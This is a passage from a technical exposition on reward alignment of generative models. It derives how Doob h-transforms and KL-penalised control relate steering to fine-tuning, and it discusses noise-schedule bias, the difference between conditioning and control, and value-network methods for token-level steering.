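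ΔV = β ( Δh/h − |∇h|²/h² )

The last part contributes −(βσ²/2)|∇h|²/h² to the equation, and the squared gradient of V contributes the same amount with a plus sign. They cancel. Multiplying what remains by h/β gives

∂h/∂t + b·∇h + (σ²/2) Δh = 0, with h(x, 1) = exp( r(x)/β )

This equation is linear and is the continuous form of the averaging property of h. By the Feynman–Kac formula, its solution is the average of exp(r/β) over the base model's possible futures from (x, t). The best added drift, (σ²/β) ∇V, therefore equals σ² ∇ log h, the same drift that reweighting the steps produced.

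Estimating h no longer requires a maximisation over controllers. Averaging the exponentiated rewards over runs of the frozen sampler is enough, as in Kappen's *Path integrals and symmetry breaking for optimal control theory*. Steering also needs the gradient of log h at every step, and practical methods differ mainly in how they approximate it.

The calculation assumes that V is smooth enough to differentiate. A related result by Boué and Dupuis (1998) avoids this assumption. According to Mirafzali and Marinescu, it covers bounded rewards and some unbounded ones, but not rewards that can fall without limit.

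### Brownian motion with a linear reward

A one-dimensional example has an exact solution. The base process is Brownian motion started at 0, with b = 0 and σ = 1, so its end point is distributed as N(0, 1). The reward is a·x for some constant a, and β = 1.

From position x at time t, the end point has the distribution N(x, 1 − t). The average of the exponential of a Gaussian variable is the exponential of its mean plus half its variance, which gives

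h(x, t) = exp( a·x + a²(1 − t)/2 )

V(x, t) = a·x + a²(1 − t)/2

The gradient of V equals a everywhere, so the added drift is the constant a. This V also satisfies the nonlinear equation, because its time derivative is −a²/2, its second derivative in x is zero, and half its squared gradient is a²/2. Boué and Dupuis's theorem does not cover this case because the reward has no lower bound, but the direct calculation does.

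The added drift moves the distribution of the end point from N(0, 1) to N(a, 1). Multiplying the density of N(0, 1) by exp(a·x) and normalising gives the same distribution. The expected reward is a², the KL penalty is a²/2, and the difference, a²/2, equals V(0, 0). For other temperatures β and noise levels σ, the drift is aσ²/β, so halving β doubles it.

For a = 2, other pushes score worse:

| Push | End point | Average reward | KL cost of the paths | Score |
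|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | N(0, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 throughout | N(1, 1) | 2 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 throughout | N(2, 1) | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 throughout | N(3, 1) | 6 | 4.5 | 1.5 |
| None until t = 0.5, then 4 | N(2, 1) | 4 | 4 | 0 |

The last added drift produces the same end points as the best one, but with twice the control effort. The base process would rarely produce its paths, which have no trend in the first half and a steep one in the second.

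The constant push is specific to the linear reward. Because the equation for h is linear, the h-function of a sum of final weights is the sum of their h-functions. If the final weight is exp(2x) + exp(−2x), which favours end points far from zero in either direction, the added drift is 2 tanh(2x). It is zero at x = 0, about 1.5 at x = 0.5 and close to 2 beyond x = 1. Random noise moves each path to one side, and the drift then pushes it further that way, so half the paths end around 2 and half around −2. Kappen's particle behaved similarly as it approached the wall.

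A drift can also narrow the distribution without reducing the noise. For the reward −x²/2, the added drift −x/(2 − t) pulls every path toward zero, and the variance of the end point falls from 1 to 1/2.

### Why fine-tuning has the same target

Fine-tuning replaces the base network with one that computes a different drift. If the noise stays the same, the difference between the two drifts is a push u in the sense of the control problem:

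u(x, t) = b_finetuned(x, t) − b_base(x, t)

Training the weights to maximise reward minus the path penalty is then a search for the best u, which is σ² ∇ log h. Potaptchik, Saravanan and colleagues (2026) state in *Meta Flow Maps enable scalable reward alignment* that the optimal drift is identical for steering and fine-tuning. A steered sampler estimates this drift during generation, while a fine-tuned network stores it in the weights.

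Girsanov's theorem also makes the penalty easy to compute. The training program runs both networks on the same noisy pictures, squares the difference between their drifts and divides by 2σ². This avoids computing the probability of a finished picture, which is hard to do with a diffusion model.

For the original noisy sampler of diffusion models, called DDPM, σ² equals 2η and the drift is κx plus σ² times the score. The optimal fine-tuned network must then output

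∇ log p_t(x) + ∇ log h(x, t)

which is the base model's score plus the gradient of V/β. The corresponding formula for text was the base model's logits plus V/β. This sum is also the score of the distribution proportional to p_t(x) h(x, t), which Pan, Potaptchik and colleagues (2026), in *Itô maps for any-step SDEs*, give for the steered model's noisy pictures at each time, provided the starting noise has the right distribution.

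The parallel with text does not extend to partly trained networks. A partly trained language model is always an exactly steered version of the base model for some reward, because its state contains the whole text so far. A diffusion model's state is only the current picture, and the difference between two drifts need not come from the gradient of any consistent value estimate. For example, the delayed push in the table has the same end points as exact steering, but no h-function of position and time produces it. A fine-tuned image model can therefore give the right distribution of pictures through a drift that differs from σ² ∇ log h. Training with the path penalty excludes this at the optimum, since such a drift always incurs a larger penalty.

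### Classifier guidance

Suppose that an image model draws pictures of every kind and a user wants only bicycles. A classifier gives the probability p(c | x) that a finished picture x belongs to class c. Take β = 1 and let the reward be log p(c | x), so that exp(r/β) is this probability. Averaging it over the base model's possible finished pictures gives

h(x, t) = p( c | X_t = x )

The added drift is σ² times the gradient of the log probability that the current noisy picture will turn out to be a bicycle. Dhariwal and Nichol (2021) introduced this method as classifier guidance in *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis*, and Uehara and colleagues later derived it from the h-transform. The exact version requires a classifier that predicts from a noisy picture what the finished picture will show. A classifier trained only on clean photographs computes a different function.

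Dhariwal and Nichol describe guidance as a way to trade diversity for fidelity. The sampler multiplies the classifier's gradient by a factor s, and a larger s gives more typical but less varied pictures. Only s = 1 corresponds to the h-transform for the label. Using a larger s is not equivalent to raising the final weight to the power s either. If every finished picture clearly is or isn't a bicycle, the final weight is 1 or 0, so raising it to the power s changes neither the weight nor the exact drift. The scaled sampler's added drift, however, is s times as large.

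For a clear-cut label like this, the best score from a given starting state is log h. The average reward is zero because every output satisfies the label, so the KL penalty is −log h. The penalty is 2.3 for a label that a tenth of the base model's pictures have, and 11.5 for one that appears once in 100,000.

The most extreme condition is a single end point z. For Brownian motion, the added drift is (z − x)/(1 − t), the velocity that would cover the remaining distance in the remaining time. A path still one unit away at t = 0.9 gets an added drift of magnitude 10. The KL divergence from the base process is infinite, because the base process ends at any given point with probability zero.

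*Constrained Diffusion from Binary Evaluations via Learned Doob h-Functions* (2026) measures how the strength of the guidance changes during a run when the model is steered toward pictures of the handwritten digit 3. Over the base model's noisy pictures, h has the same average at every noise level, but it varies less as the noise increases because it is harder to tell which digit a picture will become. Between step 100 and step 900 of the noising process, the variance of h fell by a factor of 492, and the average size of the guidance fell from 2.32 to 0.225. Generation reverses the noising process, so the sampler receives little guidance at first and much more as the digit takes shape. The paper's theorem guarantees the correct conditional distribution at every noise level if generation starts from noise drawn from the conditional distribution, but ordinary starting noise may not follow that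 distribution.

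## Where the equality fails even with exact values

Exact steering multiplies the base probability of each finished output x by exp(r(x)/β)/h(x₀, 0), where x₀ is the starting state. An image model draws x₀ at random, so the denominator varies from run to run and the outputs do not follow the tilted distribution. The equality also fails when some of the randomness comes from outside the model, when the sampler discards unlikely tokens, or when the fine-tuned network is too small to represent the optimum.

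### The initial value function bias

Steering changes the denoising steps and leaves the starting noise alone. Averaged over that noise, the outputs have the distribution

q(x) = E_{x₀}[ p(x | x₀) exp( r(x)/β ) / h(x₀, 0) ]

The tilted distribution would also multiply the probability of each x₀ by h(x₀, 0)/Z, because some starting noise leads to high-reward pictures more often. Domingo-Enrich and colleagues call the error from leaving these probabilities unchanged the initial value function bias. Fine-tuning has the same bias if it keeps the starting noise distribution and penalizes whole paths, because its optimal drift is the same as in steering. Both methods then produce the same distribution, which differs from p⋆.

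Suppose the starting noise X₀ and the finished output X₁ are standard normal variables with correlation ρ. The reward is a·x and β = 1, so the target is N(a, 1). From a given x₀, the base model's output follows N(ρx₀, 1 − ρ²). Tilting a normal distribution by exp(a·x) shifts its mean by a times its variance, so here the mean shifts by a(1 − ρ²) for every x₀. Averaging over x₀ gives N(a(1 − ρ²), 1). With a = 2 and ρ = 0.6, the mean is 1.28 instead of the target's 2.

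The path penalty explains the shortfall. Moving the mean by m changes the output distribution by a KL divergence of m²/2, but the path penalty is m²/1.28 because the paths from each x₀ have a variance of only 0.64. Moving the mean by 2 would give a reward of 4 and a penalty of 3.13, for a score of 0.87. Moving it by only 1.28 gives a reward of 2.56 and a penalty of 1.28, for a score of 1.28.

With ρ = 1, the sampler is noiseless, so x₀ determines the output. Control then does nothing, because any change to a noiseless path has an infinite penalty. A network with different weights could still reach the target by sending each x₀ to x₀ + 2.

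Exact steering can also get the variance of the outputs wrong, though this error does not appear when the reward is linear. For the reward −x²/2, the target variance is 0.5, but with ρ = 0.9 exact steering gives 0.73. Dandapanthula and Boffi prove the general result for Gaussian data and a reward that falls with the squared distance from a preferred point. Unless X₀ and X₁ are independent, the mean moves too little and the variance stays too large under any noise schedule.

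### Tilting the starting noise

One fix is to draw x₀ from a better distribution. Tang chooses the drift and the starting distribution separately. Solving the control problem from each x₀ gives both the drift and the value V(x₀, 0). The best starting distribution is then the ordinary noise density times exp(V(x₀, 0)/β), normalised. This has the same form as the tilted distribution, with the value in place of the reward.

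In the example, V(x₀, 0) is aρx₀ plus a constant, so the starting noise becomes N(aρ, 1), with mean 1.2. The base dynamics turn this into a shift of 0.6 × 1.2 = 0.72 in the output. Adding the 1.28 from steering gives exactly 2.

Domingo-Enrich and colleagues object that this replaces one difficulty with another, since sampling the tilted noise requires an auxiliary model. But when a generator makes a picture in one or a few deterministic steps, the starting noise is the only source of randomness. *Noise-Space Reward Alignment for Few-Step Generative Models* shows that tilting this noise is enough. If g is the frozen generator and the starting noise z is drawn with density proportional to its ordinary density times exp(r(g(z))/β), then g(z) is distributed exactly as p⋆. This works because the exponential factor is the same for every z that produces the same picture.

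The remaining problem is to sample such noise. The paper trains a flow model to produce it, and *Noise Hypernetworks* (2025) likewise changes the input noise of a fixed generator. *Learning Noise Optimization for Reward Alignment in Few-Step Generative Models* (2026) uses the rewards of slightly perturbed copies of the noise to learn how to move it, which avoids differentiating through the generator or the reward. These methods keep the image model's weights frozen but still involve training, so they fall between steering and fine-tuning.

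### The memoryless schedule

The other repair is to use a sampler whose starting noise X₀ and final sample X₁ are independent under the base model. Then h(x₀, 0) = Z for every x₀, and the bias disappears. Domingo-Enrich and colleagues call such a sampler memoryless.

Their Proposition 1 gives the condition. Training mixes noise and pictures as n(t) × noise + m(t) × picture, where m rises from 0 to 1 and n falls from 1 to 0. Within the family of samplers with drift κx + (σ²/2 + η)∇ log p_t, a sampler is memoryless if and only if

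σ(t)² = 2η(t) + χ(t)

for some function χ such that, for every t in (0, 1],

m(t′) exp( −∫_{t′}^{t} χ(s) / (2n(s)²) ds ) → 0 as t′ → 0

Setting χ = 0 always works because m(0) = 0. It gives σ = √(2η), which Domingo-Enrich and colleagues call the memoryless noise schedule. With the common flow-matching choice m = t and n = 1 − t, the schedule is σ(t) = √(2(1 − t)/t). This is infinite at t = 0, where it removes the dependence on x₀, and zero at t = 1.

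Standard normal data show why the noise must be infinite. For this flow-matching choice, the correlation between start and end is

ρ = exp( −½ ∫₀¹ σ(t)² / ( (1 − t)² + t² ) dt )

A bounded σ makes the integral finite, so some correlation always remains. For a constant σ, ρ = exp(−πσ²/4):

| Noise strength σ | Correlation ρ | Mean reached (target 2) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.82 | 0.65 |
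| 0.8 | 0.60 | 1.27 |
| 1 | 0.46 | 1.58 |
| 1.5 | 0.17 | 1.94 |
| √(2(1 − t)/t) | 0 | 2 |

Domingo-Enrich and colleagues found the same pattern when they fine-tuned a one-dimensional flow model. Constant noise produced biased distributions, while the memoryless schedule produced the tilted distribution.

A computer cannot simulate infinite noise. Dandapanthula and Boffi report that the memoryless schedule is numerically unstable near t = 0 and that practitioners use non-memoryless schedules. The table suggests that a large finite noise strength leaves only a small bias in this simple case, though the formula for ρ is specific to normal data. *Physics-Constrained Fine-Tuning of Flow-Matching Models for Generation and Inverse Problems* (2025) proves that the sampler stays memoryless when the memoryless variance 2η is multiplied by any constant between 0 and 1, although the variance is still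 infinite at the start. *Efficient Adjoint Matching for Fine-tuning Diffusion Models* (2026) instead redesigns the base process so that it is memoryless and has a linear drift.

### Training with noise and sampling without it

Most users sample from image models without noise because this takes fewer steps. For a fine-tuned model to produce the tilted distribution under any noise schedule, including none, the fine-tuning itself must use exactly the noise schedule σ = √(2η) (Domingo-Enrich and colleagues, Theorem 1).

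This is stricter than Proposition 1, which allows many schedules, because two coefficients in the drift must match. The base drift contains (σ²/2 + η)∇ log p_t, and steering adds σ²∇ log h. When σ² = 2η, as in DDPM, the coefficients are equal and the fine-tuned network learns the score of the steered model's noisy pictures, which is the score that the standard formulas for changing the noise level use. When σ² = η, the sampler is still memoryless, but the network learns ∇ log p_t + (2/3)∇ log h, and the same formulas give the wrong distribution.

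*WTF?!* (Mammadov, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives the converted noiseless flow as the base velocity plus (σ²/2)∇ log h, which is half the push of the noisy sampler. In the normal example, this flow carries each x₀ to x₀ + a. So a noiseless sampler can reach the target, provided h comes from the memoryless sampler. The conversion also works for a frozen model, since it uses only the base velocity and ∇ log h.

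Other training methods use a noisy sampler without this guarantee. In *Understanding Sampler Stochasticity in Training Diffusion Models for RLHF*, Sheng, Zhao and colleagues studied how much reward changes when the noise is removed after training. In simple Gaussian models, the difference goes to zero as the denoising process gets longer. They also fine-tuned Stable Diffusion v1.5, an open image model, with a reinforcement learning method called DDPO and slightly more noise than the standard sampler uses. In their table, the average score on ImageReward, a learned model of human preference, rose from 0.32 to 1.03 with the noisy sampler and 0.92 with the noiseless one, although their text says the noiseless sampler does better under DDPO. The gap between the samplers is small compared with the improvement, but similar average rewards do not imply the same distribution of images.

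Some recent methods give up the tilted distribution to avoid the noise. Guo, Sheng and colleagues (2026) control the noiseless flow directly in *Improved Techniques for Fine-Tuning Flow Models via Adjoint Matching*. They say this converges much faster but does not give exactly the tilted distribution. Mammadov and colleagues replace the KL penalty with a penalty for moving samples. If the base model's pictures fall into two clusters, a KL tilt makes the better cluster larger and leaves both roughly where they are, whereas a transport penalty moves pictures toward higher reward. Unlike the KL tilt, the transport method may not preserve the base model's proportions among pictures with equal reward.

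### Why a prompt causes no bias

The same factor 1/h(s₀) appears for a language model, where h(s₀) is the normalising constant Z for the prompt s₀. Some prompts have better prospects than others, just as some starting noise does. But the user chooses the prompt, and the target is a separate tilted distribution of answers for each prompt, so steering should not change how often each prompt occurs. By contrast, an image model's starting noise is an internal detail, and only the distribution of finished pictures matters.

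### Luck that the model does not control

A language model acting as an agent receives tool results and user replies that it cannot choose. Zhang's equivalence excluded this case, where conditioning and control give different answers.

Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, explains why. Weighting complete paths by exp(r/β) changes the probability of everything on them, including the environment's responses. Let Q(s, a) be the value of taking action a in state s, and s′ the state that the environment then produces. If all the reward comes at the end, conditioning gives

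Q(s, a) = β log E[ exp( V(s′)/β ) ]

A controller who cannot change the environment has instead

Q(s, a) = E[ V(s′) ]

In both cases, V(s) is still the soft average of Q(s, a) over the model's own actions, and the new probability of action a is proportional to p(a | s) exp(Q(s, a)/β). Levine calls the conditioning version optimistic, because one very good outcome can dominate the average even when disastrous outcomes are likely.

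Let β = 1, and suppose the base model is equally likely to choose a safe action with a reward of 1 or a gamble with equal chances of a reward of +3 or −3. Conditioning gives the safe action a weight of e, about 2.72, and the gamble a weight of (e³ + e⁻³)/2, about 10.07, so the gamble's probability is 79%. For control, the gamble's value is its average reward of 0, so the weights are 2.72 and 1, and the gamble's probability is 27%.

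| Policy | Probability of gambling | Actual average reward | Reward minus KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Conditioning | 79% | 0.21 | 0.04 |
| KL-penalised control | 27% | 0.73 | 0.62 |

Conditioning does worse than the base model. In the conditioned distribution, 99.8% of the gambles win, but the real coin is still fair. Lowering the temperature widens the gap between conditioning and control. At β = 0.5, conditioning gambles 96% of the time and control gambles 12% of the time.

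The correct value function depends on whether the randomness comes from the model or from outside it. In the earlier example with β = 0.1, one state gave the base model a 1% chance of earning a reward of 1. If success depends on the model's own later tokens, steering can raise that chance to about 99.5%, and the correct weight is the exact h of 221. If success depends on randomness outside the model, the chance stays at 1%, and the correct weight is the exponential of the expected reward divided by β, exp(0.01/0.1), or about 1.1.

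The same caution applies to a noisy reward. If human raters disagree about a finished answer, averaging exp(score/β) over them favours controversial answers. Averaging the scores before taking the exponential avoids this.

Levine corrects this by holding the environment fixed and finding the path distribution closest to the conditioned one that changes only the actions. *Unifying Entropy Regularization in Optimal Control* (Bhole, Mahmoudi Filabadi et al., 2025) puts both versions into one problem, with separate KL penalties for changing the policy and for changing the environment. A fixed environment gives KL-penalised control, and equal penalties give conditioning. Reversing the sign of the environment's penalty gives a pessimistic policy that plans for bad luck, which in the example gambles only 3.5% of the time. In a deterministic environment, each action has only one possible outcome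 and a finite KL penalty rules out any other, so the versions coincide. Plain text generation is deterministic in this sense, so the problem never arises there.

Steering can still match KL-penalised fine-tuning for an agent if the value takes an ordinary average over outside events and the soft average only over the model's own choices. This value is harder to calculate. Bhole and colleagues show that the linear equation for h, and the estimate of h from complete runs of the base model, require the two penalties to be equal. Averaging exp(r/β) over an agent's recorded runs estimates the conditioning value, no matter how many runs are used. The corrected value needs separate estimates of how good each possible tool result would be.

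Fine-tuning can lead to the same mistake. No real policy can produce the conditioned path distribution, so the direction of the KL divergence matters. Bhole and colleagues show that minimising KL(policy ‖ conditioned) gives control, while minimising KL(conditioned ‖ policy) gives the conditioning policy. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty minimises the first divergence. Training a model to imitate runs weighted by exp(r/β) minimises the second, so the model learns to gamble.

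Robotics researchers ran into this problem with decision transformers, networks that learn from recorded runs to predict the next action given a desired total reward. In the example, asking one for a reward of 3 always selects the gamble. *You Can't Count on Luck* (2022) gives a gambling task with three actions in which such methods fail even with infinite data. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes the failure as choosing actions for the upper tail of their rewards instead of the average. More generally, *Incoherence in Goal-Conditioned Autoregressive Models* (2025) traces it to conditioning on futures that the deployed policy will not produce.

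Conditioning on success is safer than the exponential tilt. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (2026) distinguishes the two because conditioning applies Bayes' rule once to a definite event. In a single choice, an action that succeeds twice as often gets twice the extra weight, so luck cannot give a less reliable action more extra weight than a more reliable one. Problems arise when the event, such as a payoff of at least 3, differs from what the developers want.

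### Outputs that the base model rules out

Neither steering nor KL-penalised fine-tuning can produce an output to which the base model gives zero probability, so the two methods still agree on such outputs. Supervised training on human-written answers does not have this limit, so the resulting model may produce texts that steering the base model cannot.

A softmax never assigns exactly zero probability, so outputs are usually very unlikely under a language model rather than impossible. An output that is 10¹² times less likely than a typical one under the base model needs a reward advantage of 27.6β to become equally likely. At β = 0.1, that is 2.76, which is possible on many reward scales. The equality still holds mathematically in this case, but a developer who samples from the base model will almost certainly never see the output.

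### Truncated sampling

Samplers often reintroduce zero probabilities. Top-k sampling, for example, keeps the k most likely tokens at each step, discards the rest and renormalises. Suppose the base model gives tokens A, B and C probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and their h-values are 1, 1 and 10. With k = 2, the sampler discards C if it truncates before steering, but B if it truncates afterwards.

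| Method | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact steering, no truncation | 0.18 | 0.11 | 0.71 |
| Keep the base model's top two, then steer | 0.63 | 0.37 | 0 |
| Steer, then keep the top two | 0.20 | 0 | 0.80 |

An ideally fine-tuned model with top-2 sampling follows the last row, because its probabilities already include the values. A steered sampler that scores only the base model's two most likely tokens to save computation follows the row above it and never produces C, the best choice. Top-k sampling with the same k therefore makes two equal distributions very different.

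The equality holds again if the truncated sampler is treated as the base model throughout, which means h must be an average over truncated continuations. If the h-values come from the untruncated model, the averaging property fails, so the factors no longer cancel between steps. Renormalising at each step then distorts the distribution over whole sequences, as masking did for grammars.

### Objectives for single tokens

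Applying the KL penalty token by token leaves the target unchanged if the choice of each token also accounts for later rewards and penalties, but changes it if each token is chosen to maximise only its own reward minus its own penalty.

Blondel and colleagues express the difference between energy-based and next-token models in terms of normalising constants. An energy-based model has one constant for all answers to a prompt, while a next-token model has one at each position, and the product of these constants depends on the answer. If the logits contain only immediate rewards, an answer loses probability whenever it passes through a state with many good options, because the constant there is large. Adding the value of the next state to each logit removes this effect.

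Discounting, which is common in reinforcement learning, also changes the target. It multiplies the value by a factor γ slightly below 1 at every step. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 that is already certain 100 tokens before the end counts as only 0.37 at that point, so early tokens get too little correction. Levine points out that discounting is equivalent to giving the process a 1 − γ chance of stopping at each step with no further reward. Steering can match the tilted distribution exactly only if γ = 1.

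### Networks too small for the optimum

Exact steering needs no network that represents p⋆, but fine-tuning does. Blondel and colleagues bound the consequence of imperfect logits for answers of at most H tokens:

KL(p⋆ ‖ q) ≤ 2H × (largest error in any logit)

For 100 tokens and a largest error of 0.01, the bound on the KL divergence is 2, which is too large to limit the total variation distance. With a largest error of 0.0001, the KL divergence is at most 0.02, so no event's probability is off by more than 0.1. These are worst-case bounds, and typical errors may do much less harm. Blondel and colleagues also cite a theorem that some transformer can make the error as small as desired, but the transformer's internal dimension must grow with the vocabulary, and the theorem does not establish whether training would find it.

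A value can be very hard to compute even when the reward is easy to compute. Suppose a logic puzzle has 100 yes-or-no variables. The model writes the value of one variable per token, the base model guesses each value at random, and a program checks the finished answer. If only correct answers have any weight, h after the first token is the fraction of possible completions that solve the puzzle. Nobody knows an efficient way to count those solutions. A model steered with exact values would still write a correct solution whenever one exists, and a fine-tuned network would have to do the same with a fixed amount of computation per token.

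When the network cannot represent p⋆, the approximation it reaches depends on the training method. In the earlier example of Brownian motion with the final weight exp(2x) + exp(−2x), exact steering sends half the paths to each side. If the fine-tuned model can apply only a constant push, maximising reward minus the KL penalty gives a push of about 1.8 in one direction, so the model misses half of the target. Imitating samples from the target instead matches their average, which is zero, and so leaves the base model unchanged.

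## Estimating values and steering language models token by token

To steer a real language model, developers need an estimate of the soft value after each candidate token. They usually sample answers from the base model, score each finished answer with the reward, and train a second network to predict the final score from a partial answer. During generation, the sampler divides this network's prediction for each candidate token by β, adds the result to the token's logit and renormalises. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) gives a rule of this form for token-level steering and notes that methods differ mainly in how they define or approximate the score. Even if the network made no errors, the choice of score would determine which distribution the sampler produces.

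### Fitting a value to partial answers

An answer of T tokens contains T partial answers, or prefixes, and each of them gets the reward of the finished answer as its label. *Controlled Decoding from Language Models* trains a network V_θ with the squared error

L(θ) = ½ Σ_t ( V_θ(s_t) − r(x) )²

averaged over answers x that the base model wrote. The labels are noisy, because a good opening gets a low label whenever the base model happens to finish it badly. But for a given prefix s, the expected squared error splits into two parts:

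E_p[ (V_θ(s) − r(x))² | s ] = ( V_θ(s) − E_p[ r(x) | s ] )² + Var( r(x) | s )

The variance does not depend on the network, so the best prediction is still the expected reward, although training needs more data when rewards are noisy.

If the label is exp(r/β), the best prediction is h, by the same argument. After B in the two-token example, a network trained on rewards would learn to predict 0.80, while one trained on exponentiated rewards would learn to predict 3, which is exactly h. But for a reward of 0 or 1 and β = 0.1, the labels are 1 and 22,026, so a few successes dominate the squared error.

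Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Q♯*, avoid this by predicting the whole distribution of rewards that the base model would earn from a prefix. For a reward of 0 or 1, this distribution is a single number, the chance p̂ of a correct ending. The network learns it with the cross-entropy loss

−r log p̂ − (1 − r) log(1 − p̂)

and the sampler then computes the soft value:

V = β log( 1 − p̂ + p̂ exp(1/β) )

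For other rewards, a histogram replaces p̂. The predicted distribution does not depend on β, so one trained network works at every temperature. On validation problems from GSM8K, a set of grade-school arithmetic questions, cross-entropy gave 82.3% correct answers and squared error gave 81.4%. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the figures were 67.4% and 65.4%.

A steered model also writes prefixes that the base model rarely writes, so a network trained only on base-model answers has seen few of them. Zhou and colleagues therefore collect a second round of data, in which the steered model writes up to a random position and the base model finishes the answer. The base model must finish it because h is an average over the base model's continuations, regardless of which model wrote the prefix. The second round raised accuracy to 83.5% on GSM8K and 68.5% on MATH, and further rounds brought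 no major improvement.

*Controlled Decoding from Language Models* also tests using the network's own predictions to label unfinished answers. Each label is the network's average prediction after one more token, weighted by the base model's next-token probabilities, and only the finished answer is labeled with its true reward. This version can learn from answers that other models wrote, but it still needs the base model's probabilities.

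### Scoring the candidates

A value estimate can steer the model only if it depends on the candidate token. Adding the same number V(s)/β to every logit multiplies every token's weight by the same factor, which renormalising removes. The value network must therefore evaluate sa, the prefix s with the candidate token a added.

In *Q-Steer*, Wang, Bi and Song (2026) tested this on models that write molecules as strings of symbols. They steered the models during reinforcement learning, with a budget of 10,000 scored molecules per run. In the main control experiment, token-specific values raised the average score on 19 of 23 design tasks, by 0.034 overall. Giving every token the average value at its prefix changed the score by only 0.002, and assigning the values to the wrong tokens lowered it by 0.046. The steered runs were also less diverse, with more duplicate molecules. The method rescales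 the values at each prefix to a standard spread, so its strength does not correspond to a fixed β.

Evaluating every sa takes a lot of computation. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a network that scores one candidate at a time must run 50,000 times for each token of the answer. A network that reads s and outputs a value for every possible next token needs only one run, but it is harder to train. Zhou and colleagues lost about one percentage point of accuracy with this design on both sets of mathematics problems. Han, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024), in *Value Augmented Sampling for Language Model Alignment and Personalization*, also had difficulty with it, which they attribute to the large number of possible tokens.

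Han and colleagues instead score only the k tokens that the base model considers most likely, and give all other tokens the average of those k values. If the base model uses m units of compute per token and the value network uses n, steering uses m + kn. Sampling N complete answers and keeping the one with the highest reward (best-of-N) uses N(m + n), with a reward model of the same size as the value network. For k = 20 and networks of equal size, steering uses as much compute per token as 21 runs of the base model, while best-of-128 uses as much as 256 runs. A value network one-seventh the size of the base model reduces the compute for steering to about 4 runs.

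The shortcut fails when the best token is not among the k. In the earlier truncation example with k = 2, the best token, C, receives the average value of A and B and keeps its base probability of 0.20. Exact steering would raise it to 0.71. The shortcut is still better than discarding C.

Another way to save computation is to choose among blocks of text. In the blockwise version of *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*, the base model generates K continuations of, say, 32 tokens, and the sampler keeps the one with the highest value and repeats. The value network runs only once per candidate block, but the base model generates K times as much text. Always taking the highest value differs from sampling in proportion to exp(V/β), so this method does not produce the tilted distribution even with exact values.

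### Which distribution each method targets

In *FUDGE*, the oldest of these methods, Yang and Klein (2021) trained a classifier to predict from a partial text whether the finished text would have some attribute, such as formality. For a yes-or-no goal like this, multiplying the base model's next-token probabilities by the prediction and renormalising gives the exact h-transform, as in the grammar example, provided the classifier's training texts follow the base model's distribution. The method improved results on completing couplets, keeping to a topic and making translations more formal.

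*Controlled Decoding from Language Models* extended the idea to any reward, but replaced the probability with the expected reward. According to the paper, its one-token objective is more restrictive than the one for whole answers. The replacement matters even when the reward is the log-probability that a text is inoffensive. Suppose half of the possible endings have a probability of 1 of being inoffensive and the other half 0.01. The exact h at β = 1 is the average probability, 0.505, but exponentiating the expected reward, which is the average log-probability, gives 0.1.

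Han and colleagues also use the expected reward, which does not in general solve the KL-constrained problem for whole answers, although they present it as the solution. Zhou and colleagues give a counterexample with two branches. The first always earns a reward of 0.1. On the second, the base model earns 1 with a 5% chance and otherwise nothing, so the expected reward is 0.05. As β shrinks towards zero, steering by expected reward settles on the first branch and earns 0.1, while exact steering settles on the second and reaches the reward of 1. At β = 0.1, exact steering raises the odds of taking the second branch by a factor of about 406, while steering by expected reward lowers them by a factor of 1.65.

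In the same example, steering by expected reward can also end up further from the base model. Zhou and colleagues' formula for this includes only the choice of branch. When the whole path is included, steering ends up further away if the base model takes the safe branch less than one-twentieth as often as the other branch.

One practical advantage of expected rewards is that they can be added together. Han and colleagues trained separate value networks for three qualities of a summary and added their outputs during generation, without joint training. Soft values do not add in this way, because the average of a product of exponentials generally differs from the product of the averages, so an exact method would need a new value for each combination of rewards.

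Chakraborty, Ghosal and colleagues (2024), in *Transfer Q*, tried to get closer to the optimal value by letting an already fine-tuned model finish each partial answer. For each of ten candidate tokens, this model writes one complete ending, and the reward of that ending serves as the value. An answer of 100 tokens then requires about 50,000 tokens of trial endings. The sampler also reweights the fine-tuned model's probabilities and not the original base model's, which changes the target. If the fine-tuned model had reached the tilted distribution at temperature β, exact steering at temperature α would tilt it again, to

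p(x) exp( r(x)/β + r(x)/α ) / Z′

where Z′ is a new normalising constant. With β = 0.1 and α = 1, this is the original target at a temperature of 0.091. The method does not reach even this target exactly, because it uses the expected reward.

| Method | What it estimates | Who writes the endings | Target with perfect estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and Klein | Chance that the finished text has an attribute | Writers of the training texts | Base distribution given the attribute, if the training texts match the base model's |
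| *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*, tokenwise | Expected reward | Base model | Optimum for one token at a time |
| Han and colleagues | Expected reward | Base model | The same |
| Chakraborty and colleagues | Expected reward | Fine-tuned model | A reweighted fine-tuned model |
| Zhou and colleagues | Distribution of rewards | Base model | Tilted distribution |

### Values from a small fine-tuned model

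Because the log-ratio of an ideally fine-tuned model to its base model gives differences in soft value, a developer who can afford to fine-tune a small model can read values from it and use them to steer a large one. *An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models* (2023) adds the difference between the small model's log-probabilities after and before fine-tuning to those of a large base model. *On Giant's Shoulders* (2024) includes an adjustable strength α:

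ℓ(s, a) = ℓ_large(s, a) + α [ ℓ_small,tuned(s, a) − ℓ_small(s, a) ]

Each small model scores the whole vocabulary in one run, so candidates don't need separate evaluation. The emulator paper used this combination on model families such as Falcon, where the 7-billion-parameter version is practical to fine-tune but the 180-billion-parameter version often is not. It found that a larger pretrained model mainly improved factual knowledge, whereas a larger fine-tuned model mainly improved adherence to the task.

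The combination would be exact at α = 1 if both base models had the same soft values, apart from a constant. They often don't, because h depends on how the base model continues. Suppose the small model solves a problem 50% of the time after opening A and 1% of the time after opening B, while the large model solves it 50% and 90% of the time. At β = 0.1, the small model's values favour A by a factor of 50, while the large model's own values favour B by a factor of 1.8. Changing α does not fix this mismatch and, like scaling a classifier's gradient, is not equivalent to changing the temperature.

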